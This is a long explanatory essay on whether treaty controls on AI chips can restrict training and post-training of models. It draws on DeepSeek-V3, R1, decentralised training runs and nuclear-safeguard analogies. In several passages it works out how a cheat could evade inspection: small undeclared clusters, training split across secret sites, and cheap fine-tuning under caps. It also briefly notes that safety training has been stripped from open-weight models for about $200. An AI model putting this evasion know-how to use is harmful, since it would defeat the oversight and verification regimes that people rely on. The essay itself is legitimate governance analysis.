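# How far controls on AI chips reach in a treaty, from training to the use of finished models

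## The stages of an AI model's life and the treaty tools applied to chips

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Governments already do some of this. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developer of any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Several researchers have drafted or sketched international treaties that would limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build, though none is in force. Most of these proposals depend on counting, locating and inspecting chips.

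Chips are physical objects, which makes them better suited to control by treaty than a finished AI model, which is a file. A treaty on chips can therefore make it very hard to create a powerful model while doing little about one that already exists. Its effect at each stage of a model's life depends on the hardware that stage requires.

### From pretraining to use

An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights. A computer combines the user's input with the weights to produce an output. Training finds good values for the weights. Leading systems have hundreds of billions or trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development.

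Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run. The developer starts with random weights, has the model guess the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of guesses shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved them. The arithmetic this takes is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

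Speed is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that performs 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. One H100-equivalent is that much capacity, whatever chips supply it.

Scher and colleagues list the training of DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, makes the common assumption that they reach 30% of their rated speed. At that rate, the training would take a single H100 roughly 3.7 million hours, or more than 400 years, and would take 2,000 H100s eleven weeks.

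Two thousand chips can do this training only if they are linked. Each chip works on a share of the problem, and at every step the chips have to pool their corrections before any of them can go on. The links between them are called the interconnect, and large runs need fast ones. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required reports only on clusters whose links ran faster than 100 gigabits per second.

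Post-training is any training of a model's weights after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model on a small set of examples to change its behaviour or skills, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that post-training typically takes much less compute than pretraining. Developers have since begun to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, so the claim is more reliable for fine-tuning than for post-training as a whole.

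There is also no settled way to add up compute across the stages. Published estimates of "training compute" usually cover only the final pretraining run, but the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The same model can therefore have two different totals, which complicates a treaty that sets a compute threshold.

Distillation is outside the main sequence of stages. In it, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer needs enough of the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

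People use a finished model through inference, which means running its weights to produce outputs without changing them. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the total across all answers can be large. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. They also guess that one running copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Inference scaling means using more compute per question to get better answers from the same weights, for instance by generating many candidate answers and picking the best.

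Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others, including DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

For a treaty, the important difference is between pretraining and every stage after it. A developer pretrains a model once, on thousands of linked chips, and the result is a file that can be copied. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who gets a copy, whether by download, theft or gift, can skip pretraining. Sastry and colleagues write that public weights would let "an individual with a moderate amount of machine learning expertise" bypass the compute needed for training.

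A copy of a model's weights is of little use without chips to run it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this point about automated AI research, where under most plausible regimes a cheat would need both the weights of a capable model and unmonitored chips. The problem for a chip treaty is that running the model may take far fewer chips than training it did.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors count

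Treaty drafters took most of their tools for AI from nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. Under a comprehensive agreement, a state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then count fuel assemblies and containers, measure what is inside, and compare the results with the state's figures, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the quantities to look for, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which are roughly the amounts at which a bomb can't be ruled out. It also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts, ranging from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors can plan their visits around those times.

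Seals and cameras cover the periods between inspectors' visits. A 2021 conference presentation hosted by the American Nuclear Society counted 24,800 seals and 1,563 surveillance cameras. Supplier states also limit transfers, using shared lists of materials and equipment that they export only under safeguards. In the 1990s, the IAEA began to look beyond declared sites because undeclared material had been discovered in some states. By its own count, the agency carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 sites in 2024, but it could still conclude for only 75 states that *all* their nuclear material was in peaceful use.

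The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies a similar method to toxic chemicals and their precursors. Member states declare plants and stocks, restrict trade in the listed chemicals with non-members, and admit international inspectors. A member that suspects another can also request an inspection at short notice, called a challenge inspection. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty names the convention as the model for its own challenge inspections.

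Both systems depend on the physical properties of the material they control. The material is scarce or hard to make, and instruments can measure it. A uranium sample shows how far the uranium has been enriched, and a chemical sample shows what it contains. The material also can't be copied. A state that gives away 8 kilograms of plutonium has 8 kilograms less, so inspectors can compare its records with its stock and treat a shortfall as a possible sign of diversion. This kind of accounting makes no sense for something that can be copied, because the owner can give it away and still have it.

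Nuclear weapon designs can be copied, and information about them has spread. The nonproliferation system has survived this because a design is useless to anyone without the material. Sastry and colleagues use this history to mark where the comparison between chips and uranium fails, since with AI the finished product itself can be copied.

### Why the drafters moved to the chip

A treaty that tried to put seals on models would therefore have almost no chance of working. Past government attempts to control information are not encouraging. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. MIRI explains that the draft treaty controls the hardware that trains models because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

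Sastry and colleagues name four properties that hardware has and a model file lacks. First, large clusters are detectable, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Second, the owner of a chip can exclude other people from it, and while one person uses it nobody else can. Third, a chip's capacity is given as a number on its specification sheet. Fourth, very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. On this last point chips are easier to control than nuclear goods, because each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

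Proposals of this kind now vary in strength. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes new institutions modeled on the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), with access to chips as leverage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium.

Comparing chips to uranium is slightly off, because uranium is the material being processed and a chip does the processing. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. If so, a model's weights correspond to the enriched uranium. Nuclear inspectors monitor the enriched uranium as well as the plant, but a treaty on chips covers only the equivalent of the plant and leaves out the weights.

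Controls on chips also give inspectors only a limited view of what a data centre is doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that the same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Inspectors can test uranium to learn how far it was enriched, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that they would find no physical trace in a data centre of which computation had run. Chips also emit no radiation for a border detector to pick up. AI training has no known equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they set their limits low for that reason.

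Some critics conclude that the whole project fails. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because people can copy weights instantly and train models in secret. It is right about copying, but the claim about secret training seems too strong for the largest runs, which need a building full of linked chips and as much power as a small town. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, reports the opposite view from Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification and judged that the difficulties for AI might become manageable if inspectors concentrate on the chips.

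Neither side has much evidence from practice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check whether someone had evaded a threshold by distillation, fine-tuning or splitting a run across several sites.

### Four questions for every stage

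Whether a control on chips can reach a given activity comes down to the hardware that the activity needs. Four questions bring this out:

1. How many chips does the work take? Any workable rule exempts small numbers, if only to leave households and university laboratories alone, so small jobs escape.
2. How tightly must the chips be linked? Work that needs fast interconnect has to sit in a few places that inspectors can find. Work that doesn't can spread out.
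3. For how long does it run? A job of three months gives satellites, power meters and informants time to notice. A job of one weekend probably doesn't.
4. Must each new user repeat the work? Nobody has to repeat pretraining once the weights are out, so one success or one leak serves everybody. Inference needs chips again for every answer.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if dangerous work comes to need less compute, a treaty will have to monitor more of the world's chips to achieve the same effect.

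One more term is useful. A control *binds* on an activity if nobody can do the activity without hardware that the control covers. "Cannot" has to include "cannot within any useful time", since a patient enough person could in principle train anything on a laptop. Take a rule that puts every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under inspection, which is the line in the MIRI draft:

- It binds on pretraining a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, because 16 uninspected H100s would need about 27 years.
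- It does not bind on stripping the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, which researchers did with one chip and $200, as Sastry and colleagues recount.

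## Training a large model from scratch: why it depends on chips that can be counted

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and published an unusually detailed account of how it trained the model. Most developers of comparable models don't disclose their hardware figures, so V3 is a good example of what pretraining requires. DeepSeek later built its R1 model from V3.

### One training run in numbers

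A short formula gives a good estimate of the size of a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. When a model reads a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. The word "active" matters because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion weights, but it sends each token through only a few of its specialised blocks, called experts, so about 37 billion weights do any work on a given token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

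6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. The H800 is an H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to stay within American export rules. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours and post-training only 5,000. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost $5.6 million, but that leaves out all the earlier research and trial runs, which a secret project would also have to hide.

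Runs of this size no longer need a large AI company behind them. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes training a model with 23 billion active weights on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula. A foundation named after Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the compute. Open Athena announced the run on 2 September 2026 and expects pretraining to end on 1 December. Doing that much work in 90 days still takes a cluster of roughly 1,100 H100s running at 30% of their rated speed.

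### The same run on sixteen chips

The MIRI draft lets clusters of up to 16 H100s go undeclared. At 16-bit precision and 30% of rated speed, a cluster of that size would need 22 years to train DeepSeek-V3.

A cheat could shorten the run by using 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but which an H100 processes about twice as fast. DeepSeek showed that 8-bit arithmetic works for most of the calculations in a very large training run. If the cheat also kept the chips at 50% of their rated speed, 16 chips would need 6.6 years. That assumption is generous, because DeepSeek's engineers got about a third of that speed from each chip with 8-bit arithmetic. At their pace, the run would take 19 years.

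Sixteen chips would also run short of memory. For every weight, DeepSeek's chips had to store a precise copy, the latest correction to it and two running averages, about 12 bytes in all. That comes to about 8 terabytes for 671 billion weights, while 16 H100s hold about 1.3 terabytes. The rest of the data would have to sit in slower memory and be moved back and forth, so the estimate of 6.6 years is probably too low.

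V3 used far less compute than the largest training runs even of 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts models such as xAI's Grok 4 about a thousand times above runs of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies between 6 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the generous assumptions, 16 H100s would need between 120 and 1,200 years to complete a run of that size.

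### What gives a large run away

A developer who wants the model this year therefore needs hundreds or thousands of chips, usually in one place with fast links between them. DeepSeek put eight chips in each server and joined the servers with links that carry 50 gigabytes a second. Even then, communication would have added about as much time as the computation itself if the engineers had not found a way to do both at once. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, more than 6,000 times slower. Epoch AI calculated that training a model like V3 over such connections, with no special tricks, would take 5,000 years.

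Power use is a weak clue to a training run at V3's scale. If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips drew about 2.6, which is unremarkable for an industrial site. The largest runs need so much power that their sites are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, xAI had built a 350-megawatt data centre in Memphis and planned to expand it to 1.5 gigawatts, about as much as one of the world's biggest aluminium smelters uses.

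Inspectors can also use the supply chain, which depends on a few companies. Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, these include SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which have made almost all the stacked memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. A secret data centre may be hard to spot, and several small ones can work together as one, but all their chips come from the same few factories.

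Counting chips is difficult because so many have already been sold. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents among chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon at the end of 2025. A cluster like DeepSeek's uses about one in 7,700 of these. A register that was 99.9% complete would still miss enough chips for seven such clusters.

### Snapshots and spot checks

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. The best-known early answer is *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, and much of the later work on verifying training builds on it. ("Chinchilla" is a language model from Google's DeepMind.) The scheme works like this:

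1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it and copies whatever part of the model's weights is in its memory. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the copy, called a hash, and stores it where the owner can't change it.
2. The owner keeps a record of each training run, including its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random. They check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
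4. For each hash, the owner has to produce a training record that would have led to exactly those weights. Inspectors then check whether the run in the record broke the rules.

Because the timing is random, an owner can't know when to swap in harmless weights before a copy is made. Every chip in a large training run holds part of the model, so inspectors need to find only one of those chips.

How many chips must they check? Let *p* be the chance of catching a violation that the inspectors want, and *q* the chance that one randomly chosen chip holds evidence of it. If they make their rounds once a month, they need at least

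ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

chips per round. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and hides a month-long run of 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little smaller than V3. At full speed this occupies about 1,000 chips, or 1% of the stock. If chips save a copy every ten days on average, 95% of those 1,000 will have saved one within the month, so *q* is about 0.0094. For a 90% chance of success, inspectors need about 245 checks a month, or 3,000 a year.

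Shavit estimated that policing runs of 10²⁵ FLOP across ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, if each checked a thousand chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. For a limit at V3's size and the 15.7 million H100-equivalents of 2025, the same formula gives about 365,000 checks a year, or 365 inspectors, which is still a plausible size for an agency. The calculation covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a copy saved before a run crosses the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

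Finding enough inspectors looks easier than meeting the scheme's other requirements. The scheme needs chips with software that their owners can't secretly replace, and Shavit pointed out that hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features were already in use in 2023. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish that work from AI training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, which would be an obvious way to hide training runs. Inspectors also need a way to test a training record without repeating the whole run. Scher and Thiergart reviewed the field a year and a half later and found that most of the methods still needed years of development. They called a computing site that both sides trust enough to re-run each other's work "a tall order".

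### Training over slow links

Engineers, meanwhile, have been learning to train without fast links. *DiLoCo*, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, is the basis of most of this work. It reduces how often the sites have to talk:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for many steps, say 100.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends only that difference.
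4. All sites average the differences, apply the result to the shared starting point, and begin again.

Epoch AI reports that the method still works with 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500 and reduces quality slightly. Developers can also compress the differences.

The largest run of this kind with published results produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). It was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. At least 70 participants came and went during the run, and at most 20 contributed at any one time, each with eight or more Nvidia B200 chips. They exchanged results every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits each. Exchanging results less often and compressing them cut traffic by a factor of more than 4,000. The participants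 computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds synchronising.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP (by the formula) | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), for comparison | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | one fast cluster |

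Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on several other tests. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training Covenant-72B took only a seventh of the compute used for V3.

A model's number of weights is weak evidence of how much training took place. 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record in a press release, claiming a model of 107 billion weights in July 2025, but it compares only the number of weights. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a model of 100 billion weights that his company, Macrocosmos, stopped training after two days to save money. The training used about a 5,000th of V3's compute.

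Orion-100B is still interesting for a treaty because of how it divided the work. In a DiLoCo-style run, each site needs enough memory for the entire model, so larger models need larger sites. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, which would put every Covenant participant just over the MIRI draft's declaration line. Orion-100B instead split the model into 16 pieces and put each on a single A100, an older chip. While training, it ran at about 65% of the speed the same chips would reach side by side. If this approach works for a full-length run, no site needs to be large.

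Computing time doesn't capture the full penalty of splitting training across sites. The sites' copies of the model diverge when trained separately, so each FLOP improves the model less. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a single cluster.

With that penalty, it's possible to estimate what a hidden V3 would take. Suppose a state fills secret rooms with 16 H100s each and wants the model in a year. On the generous assumptions it needs 11 rooms and 176 chips. At the speed DeepSeek really achieved, it needs 39 rooms and 624 chips. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at the top of the range for Grok 4, would need about 6,700 rooms and 107,000 chips even on the generous assumptions. (None of this counts the memory problem, which would force the rooms to share out the model as Orion-100B did.)

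Training over slow links removes the need for a large building but still requires the chips. The biggest runs would therefore leave treaty inspectors plenty to find, but training a model like V3 would leave them very little, since the 624 chips it needs are about one in 25,000 of the world's stock.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large companies that split a training run between their own data centres. The companies are the smaller worry for inspectors because each site would still draw a lot of power. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, a dozen sites would each draw several hundred megawatts. Scher and Thiergart worry more about a government that secretly links sites of perhaps 5,000 chips, and they conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

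Epoch AI thinks the supply of willing chip owners limits how large a volunteer training run can be, and that bandwidth won't be the obstacle for some time. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These comparisons suggest that volunteer runs could be 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025.

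Epoch also found that the compute used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but it still doubted that they would catch up this decade. Newer evidence supports that doubt. Compute grew eightfold in the roughly 16 months from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, or roughly fivefold a year. At that pace the gap isn't closing, though two runs are too few to establish a trend.

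### When the same ability takes less compute

All these figures are based on training methods from December 2024, but each year developers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute. This seems to me the more serious problem for a treaty, because it also helps someone with only a single room of chips.

 

Published estimates put the pace at about threefold, sixfold, or 16- to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because they include different things. An estimate that counts better training data will be higher than one that counts only changes to the model's design. The table shows how long it would take at each rate, starting from December 2024, before 16 H100s could train a model as capable as V3 in a year.

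| Yearly fall in the compute needed | If the run would have taken 6.6 years | If it would have taken 19 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 6-fold | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 60-fold | 0.5 years | 0.7 years |

By October 2026, every date in the middle and last columns has passed, except the last column's date for threefold progress. If these rates hold for small clusters, a group with the best current methods could probably train a model as good as V3 in a year on chips that it never had to declare. That is a large assumption, because a rate measured across the whole industry may not carry over to 16 chips with too little memory. For a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same calculation gives about six and a half years at threefold progress and two and a half at 16-fold.

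As training a given model comes to require fewer chips, whether a treaty can still work depends on which models are dangerous. Shavit suggests that the runs of greatest concern may be those at the frontier, whose new abilities society has had no time to adapt to, and those will keep needing many chips. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, because a model that can help a novice build a weapon can still do so when training it takes a tenth of the compute.

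Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their compute limit will grow more capable, so their draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. If the research ban worked, the rates in the table would fall. But inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers for the research ban. Without such a ban, a treaty would have to keep lowering its compute limit, and Shavit notes that smaller runs take more inspections to catch.

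## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on weights that already exist

Anyone who starts from a published model can skip pretraining, which took DeepSeek 2.66 million chip-hours for V3. They need only do post-training, and the compute for that varies by a factor of millions. Some jobs use two chips for an afternoon, while the largest that companies have disclosed use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Chip controls can do a good deal about the large jobs but almost nothing about the small ones. The post-training of DeepSeek's R1 falls between the two and is harder to classify.

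### Training a small add-on

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in a model, so it needs about as much memory as pretraining does. Low-rank fine-tuning, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2021, gets around this. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. The developer leaves each matrix W as it is and trains two thin ones, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

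new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, the two together hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The 16 is the "rank" in the method's name. An add-on this small can store limited information, so it suits a narrow skill or a change of manner better than a large body of new knowledge.

The arithmetic is also slightly cheaper, because the chips don't have to work out corrections for the frozen weights. That leaves about four operations per weight for each token instead of six. Take a model with 70 billion weights and a training set of 10,000 examples, each 1,000 tokens long, which the developer goes through three times:

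4 × 70 billion × 30 million ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Two H100s running at 30% of their rated speed would finish this in about four hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $16, though preparing the examples and repeating failed runs would cost more. The add-on is a file of about half a gigabyte. Its maker can post it online, and anyone with the same base model can then use it without repeating the work.

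The memory saving matters more for very large models. Sixteen H100s hold about 1.3 terabytes, far less than the 8 terabytes needed to pretrain V3. But V3's frozen weights take only 0.67 terabytes as 8-bit numbers, and a low-rank run needs the extra working data only for the add-on.

Fine-tuning can take much more compute than the $16 example and still be small by a treaty's standards. While developing R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base version on about 805,000 examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's technical report. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. By the usual formula, that comes to between 1.9 and 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or five to seven days' work for 16 H100s if memory were no obstacle. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires neither approval nor monitoring for training below 10²² FLOP.

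People have cheaply removed developers' safeguards from open-weight models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1 is also vulnerable to this.

### DeepSeek-R1 and a limit of 10²³ FLOP

Reinforcement learning takes more compute than fine-tuning, because the model has to produce the answers itself.

To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with the base version of V3 and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, a set of rules scored them for correctness and format, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Guo and colleagues report in *Nature* that this reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest for American high-school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read,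 and some mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base version and alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning.

This work was cheap next to pretraining. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on H800s, preparing the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1 took 41,000. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000, about 5% of the cost of training V3. DeepSeek used 512 chips, and the two training runs lasted less than 12 days between them. (These figures leave out earlier experiments on a smaller model.)

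Treaty limits are set in FLOP, and converting chip-hours to FLOP requires knowing what fraction of their rated speed the chips reached. At full rated speed, an H800 would do 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 147,000 hours. Reinforcement learning runs far below that speed, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% of rated speed for reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% for pretraining.

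| Share of rated speed | All 147,000 chip-hours | Without R1-Zero (46,000 chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 0.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| 10% | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 20% | 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| 30% | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.9 × 10²² FLOP |

The MIRI draft caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek's total exceeds the cap if its chips ran at more than 19% of their rated speed. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had broken the rule. The answer also depends on whether R1-Zero counts as part of R1 or as a separate model. If it's separate, R1 stays under the cap at any plausible speed.

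A cheat might ignore the cap anyway. Sixteen undeclared H100s could supply all 147,000 chip-hours in a little over a year, or the 46,000 needed without R1-Zero in four months. The same 16 chips would need about 22 years to pretrain V3. They would also have too little memory for reinforcement learning that changes every weight, but training a low-rank add-on instead would relieve most of that shortage. So the MIRI draft's declaration rule constrains creating V3 but probably doesn't constrain turning it into a reasoning model.

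### Reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining

R1's training soon looked small beside Grok 4's. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for Grok 3, Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025), a podcast summary and so a weaker source, xAI used equal amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

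Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and $490 million to train. If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning, Grok 4's reinforcement learning was more than 800 times the size of DeepSeek's. It's unclear whether "equal" refers to chip-hours or to FLOP, and the two differ greatly because chips work much less efficiently in reinforcement learning. But even at 5% of rated speed, 123 million chip-hours comes to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 200 times the MIRI cap and would take sixteen H100s almost 900 years.

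Newer evidence comes from Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. This evidence is closer to the case that worries treaty drafters because Cursor built its recent models on weights that another company had released. For an earlier model, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reported a 20-fold increase in reinforcement learning on the same base, so post-training used more compute than pretraining. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large body of mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

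Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi weights, and according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. That is nearly six times the compute used before Cursor downloaded the weights. If Moonshot pretrained on roughly as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V3, Cursor's part comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate is rough because it relies on a company's promotional claim, and some of the compute went into continued pretraining. Still, it would have to be too high by a factor of more than 100 for Cursor's part to fit under the MIRI cap.

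| Post-training job | Approximate FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model | 8 × 10¹⁸ | half an hour |
| Fine-tuning on the way to R1 | 2–3 × 10²¹ | 5–7 days |
| DeepSeek's work on R1-Zero and R1 | 0.3–1.6 × 10²³ | about a year |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | at least 100 years |
| Reinforcement learning for Grok 4 | 2–9 × 10²⁵ | almost 900 years |

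A treaty that only froze pretraining would still let developers improve existing models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of progress. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 does better at many useful tasks, such as programming. According to Epoch, companies don't just put more compute into post-training because the work takes a lot of experimentation and good training problems are slow to design. OpenAI was also in a hurry. These constraints are mostly a lack of time, which a treaty that halted pretraining for years would give developers.

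In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that a developer typically needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to improve a reasoning model as much as 100 times more inference compute would. Ord argues that companies managed such increases only because they started with almost no reinforcement learning compute, and that further increases will soon be impractical. Epoch AI replies that the data behind this are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

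For a treaty, the disagreement matters more for small clusters than for large ones. If Ord is right, the next big gains from reinforcement learning will need data centres too large to hide. If efficiency is improving as fast as Epoch AI suspects, developers can reproduce last year's gains on smaller and smaller clusters, as happens with pretraining.

### Attempts from scattered chips

Apart from quantity, reinforcement learning is harder to control than pretraining because its chips don't have to work together as closely.

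In reinforcement learning, most of the compute goes into generating attempts. A group of chips that holds a full copy of the model can work through its own problems without exchanging anything with other groups. It needs updated weights from time to time, and it sends back text, which is tiny compared with the weights. Only the chips that update the weights need fast links to one another. Generating attempts and updating the weights can also overlap, if the developer accepts that some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

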